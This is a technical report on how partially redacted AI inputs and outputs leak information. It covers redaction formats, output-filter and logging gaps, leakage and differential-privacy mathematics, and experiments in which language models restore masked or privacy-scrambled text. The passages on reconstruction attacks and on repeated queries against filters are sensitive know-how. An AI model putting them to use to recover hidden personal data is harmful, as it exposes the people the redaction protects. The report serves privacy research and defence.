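# Information leakage through partially redacted AI outputs

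## What redaction hides and what it leaves visible

Redaction means hiding chosen parts of a text and releasing the rest. Software redacts the inputs and outputs of AI systems, mostly to remove personally identifiable information (PII), meaning details that single out a person, alone or in combination. Operators also use redaction to hide passwords, access keys and passages they want a model to withhold. A span is a continuous stretch of text that a tool hides as one unit, such as a surname or an account number, and a placeholder is whatever replaces it.

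When a black bar covers text on paper, readers can still see the bar's length and the words before and after it. A row of asterisks in a chatbot's answer has the same weakness. An observer may be able to work out some of the hidden text from what is left.

### Where redaction happens in an AI system

A program built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) combines text with instructions and sends the resulting prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of the text end up with the model's provider, in the application's logs, and in the traces that engineers keep for debugging. Redacting a name before sending the prompt keeps it out of all these places. The program can keep its own list of which placeholder stands for which value and use it to restore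 the real values in the answer.

An output filter checks the model's answer and blocks or masks parts of it before release. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails that covers both prompts and answers. In one setting it withholds the whole text and displays a fixed message, and in another it replaces each detected item with a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes the product's limits. If a customer has turned on logging of model calls, the log keeps the original prompt regardless of what the filter did to it. The filter also returns a diagnostic record that contains the detected value in full so that the application can use it.

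Logs therefore need their own redaction. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers, hides stored passwords and keys when a job prints them to its log. GitHub does not guarantee that this works, because a program can transform a secret before printing it and the service can hide only the secrets that the current job uses.

Agents create another route for leaks. An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to search a mailbox or open a file, and decides its next step from the results. Each result enters the model's context window, which is all the text available to the model when it writes, and may contain personal details that no user typed. The AWS filter doesn't check tool results or what the model passes to a tool, so if a model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes files, the address goes into the file unmasked. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*,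 a component for building agents, has separate settings for redacting user input, model output and tool results, but only the setting for user input is on by default.

### One sentence, redacted five ways

A redaction tool might find the name, town and phone number in the invented sentence "Call Ruth Calder in Halifax on 555-0142, but not during her Tuesday dialysis."

| Form | Result | What it still displays |
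|---|---|---|
| Deletion | `Call in on , but not during her Tuesday dialysis.` | Broken grammar, which gives away where the gaps are and roughly what filled them |
| Masking | `Call *********** in ******* on ********, but not during her Tuesday dialysis.` | The position and length of each span |
| Type tags | `Call [PERSON] in [TOWN] on [PHONE], but not during her Tuesday dialysis.` | What kind of thing each span was |
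| Numbered tags | `Call [PERSON_1] in [TOWN_1] on [PHONE_1], but not during her Tuesday dialysis.` | The kind and, in a longer text, which mentions belong to the same person |
| Surrogates | `Call Alice Tan in Norwich on 555-0187, but not during her Tuesday dialysis.` | The kind and the format, with nothing to mark which words are false |

All five versions still describe a woman who has dialysis on Tuesdays.

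Real redaction tools don't fit the table neatly. Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, ran a made-up message through Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, once for each of four forms of redaction. They define masking as disclosing only a span's position, but in their example eight asterisks replace the eight characters of "Jane Doe", which also reveals the name's length. The mask over the email address leaves its last two letters visible. The house number, 123, remains in every version, including the one where Presidio replaced the street with an invented one.

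Some tools deliberately leave part of a redacted value visible. LangChain's masking option keeps the last four digits of a payment card readable for customer service staff. Another of its options replaces the value with a hash, a short code computed from it. The same email address always gives the same code, which helps with counting how often someone appears. This also lets anyone with a list of candidate addresses hash each one and look for a match, unless the program mixes a secret into the calculation.

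Yashwant and colleagues number the tags in redacted résumés so that a model can match repeated mentions of the same person and distinguish that person from the referee. Privacy Filter, a free redaction model that OpenAI (2026) released in April, does not number its tags. In the sample email that OpenAI published to announce it, the recipient and the sender both become [PRIVATE_PERSON]. But numbering can give one person two different tags. In the résumé scheme, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] while "Andre" on its own becomes [PERSON_2].

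Surrogates keep a text more readable than other kinds of redaction, and they make a real name that the tool missed hard to spot among the false ones. They can still preserve a good deal of information about the originals. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) describes a method in which a language model goes through a text word by word and replaces each identifying item with a realistic one of the same type. Under its instructions, numbers keep the same length as the originals, and the sample replacement for "John Doe" is "David Smith", which is also an English-sounding male name.

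### The details that stay

Redaction tools mostly target direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, which can each single out a person. Indirect identifiers, such as age, town and occupation, can do so only in combination. Yashwant and colleagues deliberately leave city, state and employer in their résumés, because the task needs them and because a city and state alone do not identify anyone. That is true, but readers see the city and state alongside the employer and other details, and the combination can identify a person.

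The standard illustration comes from US census data. Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports Latanya Sweeney's 2000 finding, based on the 1990 census, that five-digit ZIP code, gender and full date of birth were together likely to be unique for 87% of the population. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and found 63% for the ZIP code version. To put names to these people, an observer would also need another list that links the three details to names.

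Clues about a hidden span reach an observer through four channels:

- **Length.** Eleven asterisks rule out every name that does not have eleven characters. The channel also works on text that nobody can read: an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can often tell which website someone is visiting from the size of the page.
- **Surrounding text.** "Her" removes about half of all candidates, and "Tuesday dialysis" removes nearly all of the rest.
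- **Placeholder type.** A tag such as [PASSPORT_NUMBER] discloses that there was a passport number to hide, and it tells a guesser which list to guess from.
- **Repeated queries.** An observer who can ask again can compare answers to slightly different questions, or submit guesses and watch which ones the filter blocks.

### What counts as leakage

Leakage is the improvement in an observer's guess about hidden content that comes from seeing the redacted output. A correct guess doesn't by itself show a leak, since someone could guess a weak password like "123456" on the first try without seeing any output. *Self-Defense* (Athanasiou, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2024) uses this distinction to explain how the field of quantitative information flow measures leaks. Researchers compare an observer's chance of guessing correctly before and after seeing a system's output, and attribute only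 the difference to the system.

For an observer who gets one guess at the exact secret, the calculation is short. Write P(s) for the probability that the observer gives to secret s beforehand, and P(o | s) for the chance that the system produces output o when the secret is s. Without the output, the best strategy is to name the likeliest secret, and it succeeds with probability maxₛ P(s). With the output, the observer picks the best guess for each possible o, and the average success rate is the sum over all outputs. Dividing gives

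leakage = ( Σₒ maxₛ P(s) P(o | s) ) ÷ maxₛ P(s)

A value of 1 means the output did not help, and a value of 10 means it made a correct guess ten times more likely. Athanasiou and colleagues also consider observers who want only a fact about the secret, such as whether a user is near a hospital. An insurer reading Ruth Calder's sentence might not care about the exact surname.

This definition starts from the observer's background knowledge, which may come from other documents, acquaintance with the people involved, or whatever an attacking model memorised in training. That knowledge greatly affects how to interpret the evidence, because a hidden detail can be revealed in three different situations.

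**The tool missed the span.** The name is still in the text, so readers don't have to infer it, and the remedy is better detection. Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 personal details. One design used fixed text patterns plus the applicant's name, which the system already had. It caught 800 details but missed all 100 referees' names, because names follow no fixed pattern and the system had only the applicant's. The three designs with a trained name recogniser caught all 900 details, but this is weak evidence because the 100 referees shared only five names and every résumé had the same layout. OpenAI says its own tool can miss, among other things, uncommon names, initials, names that follow regional customs, and passwords split up by surrounding code.

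Even when a tool hides a span, an observer can use its length, the context or the tag to infer what it said. Preventing this requires hiding more of the text or choosing a different placeholder, not detecting names more accurately. Ochs and Habernal stress that tools for removing PII offer no formal guarantee here, unlike differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of any output.

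If an attacker has the original document, or uses a model that memorised it, they need the redacted copy only to identify the document. Ochs and Habernal suspect that this accounts for much of the reported success of attacks on redacted text, because researchers often test on well-known public documents with models whose training data is secret. A high score in such a test is weak evidence that an attacker who has never seen the original would succeed. Requiring protection even against someone who has the original is impractical. Ochs and Habernal cite legal scholars who redacted court documents to that standard, the strictest reading of European privacy law, and ended up with useless text.

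### A surname in bits

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so each bit an observer gains halves the number of remaining possibilities.

In an example with invented numbers, a tool masks a surname, and the observer knows only that it is one of 10,000 equally likely surnames. That is 13.3 bits of uncertainty. The mask has one asterisk per letter, which reveals the surname's length. 15% of the surnames have that length, so 1,500 remain, or 10.6 bits. The surrounding sentence contains a clue that fits one surname in 50, regardless of length, which leaves 30 surnames, or 4.9 bits.

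Neither clue identified anybody on its own, but together they made a correct guess 333 times more likely and left 30 names, few enough to check by hand. Their effects multiply only because the clues are independent. If the context clue were that the family is Polish, and Polish surnames tend to be long, length and context would give some of the same information and the list would shrink by less.

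A mask's length doesn't always reveal information. Every local phone number in the format 555-0142 has eight characters, so eight asterisks rule out none of them. For surnames, the formula above shows that when all candidates are equally likely and the mask gives the exact length, leakage equals the number of different lengths on the list. If the 10,000 surnames came in twelve lengths, the mask would make a correct guess twelve times as likely on average. The increase would be larger than average for people with unusually short or long names.

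Because real surnames are not equally common, an average in bits can make a redacted name seem safer than it is. Suppose one surname has a probability of one half and the other 9,999 share the remainder equally. The uncertainty is 7.6 bits, the same as for a list of about 200 equally likely names, but guessing the most common surname is right half the time. The meaning of a leakage figure therefore depends on whether it describes the average uncertainty or the chance of a correct guess.

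### Why language models are good at filling gaps

The clue in the surname example came from the surrounding text, which language models also use to predict words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 44% to "all", 33% to "the", and smaller probabilities to other words. To write, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

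Training consists of making such predictions over an enormous body of text and adjusting the model to improve them. A model can better complete a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies if it has learned that they are flowers, and to complete "'A Room of One's Own' was written by", it has to have learned about Virginia Woolf. The second task is very close to recovering a redacted name, and a model does billions of similar exercises in training. Some models are trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text using the words on both sides. An ordinary left-to-right model can do much the same if given the whole redacted passage and asked what belongs in the gap.

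In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, supplying the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. Shannon then replaced those letters with dashes, which removed more than two thirds of the passage, and pointed out that an exact twin of the reader could in principle restore the whole text by making the same guesses. Shannon estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information once the reader has seen the previous hundred letters or so, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

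Shannon's dashes marked predictable text, however, whereas redaction tends to remove text that is hard to predict. The reader's misses came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could still continue in several ways, and a name or an account number has thousands of possibilities. Skill at prediction therefore helps unevenly. It helps a lot in recovering a hidden town from a paragraph full of local detail, but it doesn't help with the last four digits of a phone number unless the model saw that number in training. The same skill is useful for defence, since a program has to use context to recognise that a word is somebody's name, and OpenAI built Privacy Filter by converting a language model into a detector. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats language models both as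 tools for anonymizing text and as a threat to text that has already been anonymized.

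## What can be proved about partial disclosure

A hospital database might answer questions with counts but never release a patient's record. Someone asks how many patients on a ward have hepatitis and gets the answer 12, then asks how many have it apart from the patient in bed 4 and gets 11. Together, the two counts reveal that the patient in bed 4 has hepatitis, even though neither count names anybody. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their results apply to any system that hides part of its data and answers questions about the rest.

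### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

An obvious defence is to add small errors to the counts. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows how large those errors must be to protect privacy. In its model, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, say 1 for hepatitis and 0 for none. A user picks any set of these people and asks how many have a 1. The server's answer may be off by at most E.

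An observer with no limit on queries or computing time can ask about every possible set of people, then search for a list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. The true list fits, so the search will succeed. Suppose the list it finds marks k people 0 whose true bit is 1. One of the queries was about exactly these people, and their count is k on the true list and 0 on the observer's. Both counts lie within E of the server's answer, so k is at most 2E. The same argument covers people wrongly marked 1, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the observer gets at least 960 right.

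Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, so the paper's main result is a practical version of the attack. The observer asks about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen sets, then looks for values between 0 and 1 that fit the answers. The observer finds them with linear programming, a standard method for solving many inequalities at once. Rounding these values recovers nearly the whole database if the server's errors are well below √n.

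The square root comes from the way mistakes cancel. If a candidate list is wrong about a sizeable share of people, its mistakes in a random set partly offset each other but still typically throw the count off by something like √n. A server with smaller errors than that can't cover the discrepancy, so each random query has a fair chance of eliminating the bad candidate, and enough queries eliminate all of them. For 10,000 patients √n is 100, or 1% of the database. (The theorem gives a rate of growth, so 100 is not an exact threshold.)

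The attack works only if the observer can choose who is in each set and ask a great many questions, and the server answers them all. Limiting the questions helps a lot. Dinur and Nissim also describe a server that withstands any observer limited to T steps of work, even though its answers are off by only about √T. An AI system that answers free-form questions about a confidential file doesn't fit the model exactly, since the theorem concerns counts over a fixed list of bits. Still, a user can ask such a system hundreds of narrow questions, and small random errors in its answers are unlikely to protect the file for long.

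### Refusals that inform

A server can refuse some queries instead of making its answers less precise. In this approach, called query auditing, a program called the auditor keeps a record of earlier queries and refuses a new one if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose somebody's value.

Suppose a database holds three secret numbers, a, b and c. An observer asks for the largest of the three and learns that it is 9, then asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 9, the auditor can safely give it, because the observer still can't tell which of a and b is the 9, and c could be anything up to 9. If the answer is below 9, giving it would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. Because it refuses only in that case, anyone who knows how the auditor works can conclude from the refusal that c is 9.

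Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, traced the fault to the auditor's use of the true answer in deciding whether to refuse. Existing methods for checking a finished list of answers for breaches fail when an auditor runs them as queries arrive, because they ignore what a refusal reveals. Instead, the auditor should decide whether to refuse using only the past queries, the past answers and the new question. The observer has the same information and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, the auditor considers every answer that "the larger of a and b" could have, given the 9. Some of those answers would expose c, so the auditor refuses whatever the true numbers are.

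This means fewer useful answers, because the auditor now also refuses when a is 9 and the reply would have been harmless. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that the approach works for queries about maximums if a breach means that the observer learns a value exactly. For sums they used a definition closer to this report's sense of leakage, under which the observer's probability that a value lies in some small interval must not change much. They titled the journal version *Denials leak information* (2013). *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed an auditor for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

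An output filter that blocks a language model's answer for containing a secret bases its decision on the secret, so its refusals can leak information about it. A filter that checks only the user's question and holds no copy of the secret avoids this leak but has to block many harmless questions.

### Differential privacy

UT Austin's lecture slides *Query Auditing* list random noise as an alternative to auditing. Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise to add. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* traces differential privacy to a setting where all access controls already work but the statistics the owner means to publish are still a risk.

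The definition compares two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's record. A randomised program M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data makes no output more than e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 163,000 at ε = 12. If an observer initially thinks a hypothesis about one person has a 0.1% chance of being true, seeing the output can raise that to at most about 0.3% with ε = 1, but could raise it above 99% with ε = 12.

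A survey with coins shows how a program can meet the definition. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer the sensitive question truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of saying "yes" is 3/4 for someone whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Any answer could have come from the coin, so respondents can deny that theirs was truthful. The researcher can still estimate the overall share of people whose true answer is yes, because the coins' effect is known.

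If the researcher asks the same person again with fresh coins, the probability of two yeses is 9/16 if the true answer is yes and 1/16 if it is no. The ratio is now 9, and ε has doubled to 2.2. After ten rounds the ratio can reach 59,049. Under the composition rule, budgets add up across everything a program releases about the same data.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) is the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the method of matching the noise to the most that one person could change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise averaging 1/ε in size is enough. Composition, the rule that the ε values of separate answers add up, explains how this fits with Dinur and Nissim's theorem. If a server must answer 10,000 counts with a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of only 0.0001, so the noise averages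 10,000. In a database of 10,000 people, that much noise makes the answers useless, and the observer can't rebuild the database from them.

The guarantee also survives later processing. The factor e^ε stays the same whatever someone does to the output, with any amount of computing power and any language model, as long as they don't go back to the original data. If an attack on differentially private text succeeds, the mathematics still holds, but either the privacy budget ε was too large to protect much or the attacker also had information from another source.

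A fixed mask can't satisfy the definition. If two documents differ only in a name, Ruth Calder in one and Ana Li in the other, a tool that replaces each character of the name with an asterisk always prints eleven asterisks for the first and six for the second. The output with eleven has probability 1 for the first document and 0 for the second, and no finite ε allows that ratio. Replacing the name with a [PERSON] tag makes these two outputs identical. But the definition covers every change to a person's data, and if the second document also moves the dialysis from Tuesday to Thursday, the outputs will always differ. A program without randomness can satisfy the definition only by printing the same thing for all such documents, regardless of their contents.

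Adding more kinds of detail to the tool's list narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Ochs and Habernal point out that European law counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, so the list can never be complete.

### A redactor that misses one time in fifty

Some redaction tools involve chance, because a detector built on a language model can give different results on the same text. This randomness doesn't protect the text. Suppose a redactor misses a certain name in 2% of runs, independently each time. The chance that it hides the name in all of 100 runs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The chance of at least one exposure is therefore 87%, and it passes 50% at the 35th run. An observer who compares the 100 outputs can easily spot an exposed name, because about 98 of them have a placeholder where the others have the name.

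No ε satisfies the definition for this redactor, because the output containing "Ruth Calder" has a probability of 2% if that is the name and zero if it isn't. Researchers often use a looser version of differential privacy that also allows a failure probability, δ. This redactor would need a δ of at least 0.02. Since δ adds up over runs, it would reach at least 1 after 50 runs, and the guarantee would no longer provide any protection.

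The 87% figure depends heavily on the runs being independent. A tool with no randomness gives the same result every time it runs on the same text. If it misses 2% of names, the chance that a given name is exposed is 2% after one run and still 2% after a hundred, but the names it misses are exposed in every copy. Real tools probably lie in between, since some names are harder to recognise than others. If a tool never misses half of all names and misses the other half in 4% of runs, its average miss rate is still 2%, and the chance of exposure after 100 runs, averaged over all names, is 49%. Dependence can also raise the chance of exposure. A tool that failed exactly once in every 50 runs would be certain to expose the name by the 50th.

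An operator can't use an average miss rate from a single pass over a test set to predict what will leak when an agent reads the same customer file a hundred times. The operator would have to run the tool repeatedly on the same text, and on the same name in different sentences, because even a deterministic tool can catch a name in one sentence and miss it in another. Redacting once and storing the result keeps misses from accumulating over repeated reads. The same approach works for differential privacy, where reusing a stored noisy answer uses no more of the privacy budget.

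### Differential privacy for words

Text has no rows, so it isn't obvious what one person's record is. One popular approach treats each word as a record and replaces it at random. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea et al., 2025) describes two families of such methods. The first converts a word into an embedding, adds noise to it, and outputs the word nearest to the result. An embedding is a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have embeddings that are close together. The second family picks a replacement at random from a list of candidates, with words of similar meaning more likely to be picked. Both can leave a word unchanged.

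Hiding every word equally well among all others would destroy the text, so most of these methods use a weaker definition. For words x and x′ at distance d(x, x′), and any output word z,

P[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) × P[M(x′) = z]

From the output, it is harder to tell two close words apart than two distant ones. With ε = 1, the factor is 1.6 for two words at distance 0.5 and 403 for two at distance 6. Such a method may hide which northern English city a sentence mentions without hiding that it mentions a city. The meaning of ε also depends on how each method measures distance, so the same value can give strong protection in one method and almost none in another. The low, medium and high budgets that Meisenbacher and colleagues took from the original papers were 0.1, 1 and 2 for one method and 1, 10 and 20 for another.

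The privacy budgets for individual words add up across a text. Restaurant and shop reviews in the data averaged 209 words, so a budget of 3 per word comes to about 625 per review. Even without the distances between words, which multiply the exponent, e⁶²⁵ has 272 digits, and a limit that large guarantees no meaningful privacy for the review as a whole. These methods also replace words one for one, so the output reveals exactly how many words the original had.

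*Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample of text sanitized at ε = 8. The original begins with a man called Tony who lives in Taichung, Taiwan, and comes from Nova Scotia. The sanitized version is badly ungrammatical and turns his Taiwanese wife into "taiwanese babies", but it still contains his name and all three place names.

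### Attacks on word-level private text

Pang and colleagues asked language models to undo this treatment. They took 284 passages from WikiMIA, a collection drawn from Wikipedia pages about events, and cut each to 64 words. They gave each model the scrambled text, said the model might have seen the original, and asked it to recover that original. At ε = 12 per word, the success rates of five prominent models ranged from 72% for LLaMA-2 70B to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

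A tagging program marked names, places, dates, numbers and similar items in the original. The attack counted as successful on a passage if it restored even one item that the scrambling had removed, which is a generous definition. Restoring "59th" in a passage about the 59th Eurovision Song Contest would be enough. Pang and colleagues also report the share of missing items that each model restored and the share of the items it added that were correct. Both are much lower than the success rate. The ranges below are for the same five models.

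| Budget per word | Passages with at least one item restored | Missing items restored | New items that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 12 | 72–94% | 23–56% | 31–56% |
| ε = 8 | 44–77% | 8–27% | 13–30% |
| ε = 4 | 0.4–9% | up to 1% | up to 2% |

At ε = 12, an attacker would get many true details mixed with about as many false ones, or more. At ε = 4, the attack hardly works, but the text is too distorted to be much use to anyone. Pang and colleagues cite the US Census Bureau to defend 12 as a commonly used budget, but the Bureau set its budget for the release of a whole census. Theirs applies to each word, so the total for 64 words is 768.

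The tests also covered a method that paraphrases the whole text under differential privacy. Success rates were lower, at 5% to 34%, but this does not indicate better protection, because the paraphrases left most of the identifying items in place and the measure counts only missing items. In the Eurovision passage, the paraphrase still named Copenhagen and the previous year's winner.

### Memory or inference

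Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, so the models may have recognised the passages instead of working them out. The outputs suggest that they recognised them at least some of the time. The Eurovision passage breaks off at the words "two semi-finals on", but Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA-3 70B both added the dates and the presenters' names. These details were in neither the original passage nor the scrambled version, so they must have come from training.

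Pang and colleagues at first attribute their results to this exposure, then concede that they could not determine how much it mattered. They also tested smaller open models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained further on pairs of scrambled and original Wikipedia text. At ε = 12 the best of these restored at least one item in 64% of passages from its original training data, and in 64% of WikiMIA passages that the researchers say it had never seen. It restored 19% of the missing items in the first set and 18% in the second. Memory of the particular text therefore seems to have made almost no difference to this model, but it could still account for most of the restoration by a large commercial model, because small models memorise less. Pang and colleagues conclude only that the small models weren't capable enough to settle the matter.

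An attack that barely uses a language model is better evidence that memory isn't necessary. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from Bayes' rule. For an output word y, the best guess at the original is the word x that maximizes P(x) × P(y | x), the same product as in the leakage formula in the previous section. P(y | x) comes from the replacement method, which the attacker is assumed to know, and P(x) is the frequency of x in ordinary text.

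In an invented example, the output is "Leeds". The method leaves "Leeds" unchanged 20% of the time and turns "London" into "Leeds" 5% of the time, but London appears ten times as often as Leeds in texts of this kind. Multiplying each probability by the word's relative frequency gives 0.2 for Leeds and 0.5 for London, so the attacker should guess London. The surrounding words can shift the odds further. To use them, Tong and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a candidate fits its scrambled context.

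The frequencies came from sentences that did not overlap with the targets. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with ε = 4, the attack recovered 50.6% of the replaced words exactly from frequencies alone, and 50.8% when it also used BERT. The frequency-only attack uses no trained model, so its success cannot come from a model having memorised the targets. Context mattered more in another test on the same data with ε = 2, where it raised the estimated upper limit on any attacker's success by 30%.

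This result shows that word-level methods can leak heavily through their own statistics. It doesn't show that half of all hidden names can be recovered, because the replaced words were the ones the method treats as sensitive by default, and a common word with a few plausible substitutes is much easier to guess than a surname. The result is also consistent with the failure of Pang and colleagues' attack at ε = 4, since the two groups attacked different methods, whose privacy budgets aren't on the same scale.

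Meisenbacher and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to Yelp reviews, posts on a mental health forum, and emails from the energy company Enron. They gave a language model three examples of scrambled text with the originals and asked it to restore the rest. Then they tested whether a classifier could identify the author. For Enron emails scrambled at ε = 10 with the method that Pang and colleagues attacked, a classifier trained on ordinary emails identified the right author 12% of the time. After GPT-4o mini restored the emails, its accuracy rose to 23%, compared with 38% for the originals.

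A better-prepared attacker, who trains the classifier on text treated the same way as the target, got 28% without the restoration and 26% with it. On the Yelp reviews at ε = 1, restoration cut this attacker's success from 74% to 26%, probably because the language model had replaced the reviewers' writing habits with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that data owners run a restoration attack on their own text before release for extra protection. But naming an author differs from recovering a hidden word, and a rewrite can hide a writer's style while restoring the facts.

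The Enron emails have been public since 2003 and are in widely used training collections, so this study doesn't rule out memorization either. One of its examples suggests that public availability alone doesn't guarantee recovery. Under the strict budget, scrambling an email about meeting Karen and a weekend in Bolinas introduced many false clues, including "carlito", "snowman" and "cotswolds". GPT-4o mini used them to produce a fluent message about Carlito, Snowman and an overcrowded Cotswolds.

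Ochs and Habernal have the same doubt about attacks on ordinary redaction, and they argue that only text that has always been private can settle it. But other researchers can't get such text to check the result. For word-level privacy, the direct test would run one attack with one large model on matched passages, half public and half never published. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Meisenbacher and colleagues did this. Until someone does, the 72% to 94% is best read as a result about famous text under a loose privacy budget. Newer and larger models mostly did better in that experiment, so current ones would probably score higher on the same passages, but the improvement could come from better memory as much as from better inference.

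### What the guarantee leaves out

A small and correctly calculated ε still permits many inferences. Microsoft describes the aim of differential privacy as a system that behaves in essentially the same way whether or not any one individual is in the data. An observer can still learn facts about a whole population and apply them to a person. If a clinic publishes differentially private statistics showing that nine in ten of its patients have kidney failure, anyone who knows that Ruth Calder goes there can infer that she probably has it. They could have inferred the same if the clinic had left out her record, so by this definition the statistics did not harm her privacy, though she may well think they did.

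The definition also limits only how much a release adds to what an observer already knows. If the observer already has the original document, or uses a model that memorised it, the inequality still holds but gives no protection.

Finally, the guarantee covers only what the designer counted as one record. If a record is a word, the privacy budget for a whole letter is the sum of its words' budgets, which may be too large to give meaningful protection. If a record is a document, the guarantee covers one document, but Ruth's dialysis may be mentioned in a dozen emails by other people.

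## Experiments that restore masked words from the surrounding text

Ordinary masking has no guarantee like that of differential privacy, so researchers test it by attacking it. They mask a text whose original they have, use a program to fill the gaps, and count the correct answers. As with word-level privacy, these answers may come from the context or from memorization of the original. In some experiments, the program could also use newspaper articles about the same events. Most of the disagreement over these experiments is about which of these sources the correct answers came from.

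### Filling gaps with the help of other documents

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, controlled what their program could look up. The attack handles one masked document at a time:

1. A search algorithm picks the 100 most similar documents from a database that stands for the attacker's background knowledge.
2. The program cuts these documents into overlapping passages of about 600 characters.
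3. For one gap, a second search model compares the words around the gap with every passage and ranks the passages. Its training taught it to prefer passages that contain the missing words. If the gap follows "lives in the German city of" and the answer is Aachen, a passage about Aachen being the westernmost city in Germany is a good match.
4. A language model reads the best passage or passages together with the text around the gap and writes a guess.
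5. The guess replaces the mask, and the program moves on to another gap, in random order, until none is left.

The test documents were 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and 298 clinical notes about 85 invented patients. Human annotators had marked the identifying spans in the court rulings as direct or indirect. The table shows the share of masked spans that the smaller of two language models (335 million parameters) restored exactly.

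| Documents the attacker can search | Wikipedia biographies | Court rulings, direct identifiers | Court rulings, indirect identifiers | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 18.3% |
| General background | 7.6% | 0.8% | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| The same, plus the originals of other documents of the same kind | 9.6% | 0.8% | 15.4% | 42.3% |
| The same, plus the original of the masked document | 80.1% | 28.6% | 68.9% | 90.9% |

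For the biographies, neither a database of 4.7 million other Wikipedia articles nor the addition of about two million biographies of other people helped much. Recovery jumped to 80% only when the database contained the unmasked biography itself, which makes the attack mainly a search for a matching document.

Even 6% overstates the attack's success at restoring names, because the masking tool hid every item it recognised, including numbers. Without any background documents, the model restored 51% of ordinals such as "first", 28% of other plain numbers, and under 1% of people's names. When it could search every biography except the right one, it still restored only 2.5% of the names.

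Background documents helped more with the court rulings, where recovery of indirect identifiers rose from 0.9% to 12.1%. But the general database for these rulings was unusually informative. Besides 28,569 summaries and reports from the court, it held three articles about each test case, which a language model had written from the ruling itself. An attacker with that database has something close to press coverage of the case. Similarly, each patient had three or four clinical notes on average, so the originals of the "other" notes often described the same person.

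The second language model, a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, did not change the overall findings. It restored 5.7% of direct identifiers with the general database but only 0.9% with the larger one. When the original was available, it restored 39% of indirect identifiers, far fewer than the small model did, partly because it tended to reword what it found.

Charpentier and Lison also checked whether filling the gaps helps identify the person. A separate program ranked the names of all 127 applicants for each court ruling. With the gaps still masked, the right name was among the top ten in 28% of rulings, compared with about 8% for random ranking. After the small model filled the gaps using every ruling except the right one, the figure was 29%. So the masked text already contained some clues to identity, and the restored words added almost nothing.

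In one Polish case, the program had to fill in the names of the applicant and of the official who represented the Polish government. Without background documents, it wrote the same name, Jan Klimczak, for both. When it could search other rulings, it correctly named the official, J. Wołąsiewicz, but gave the applicant somebody else's name. It still got the applicant wrong even when the original ruling was in the database, because rulings of this kind open with nearly identical sentences and the search can easily return the wrong one.

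### Models that trained on the original text

An attacker doesn't need a database if the model was trained on the original texts. Lukas, Salem and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) using GPT-2, which is now mostly of historical interest. They trained copies of it further on European court cases, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. Then they masked people's names in those texts and used the trained models to fill them in.

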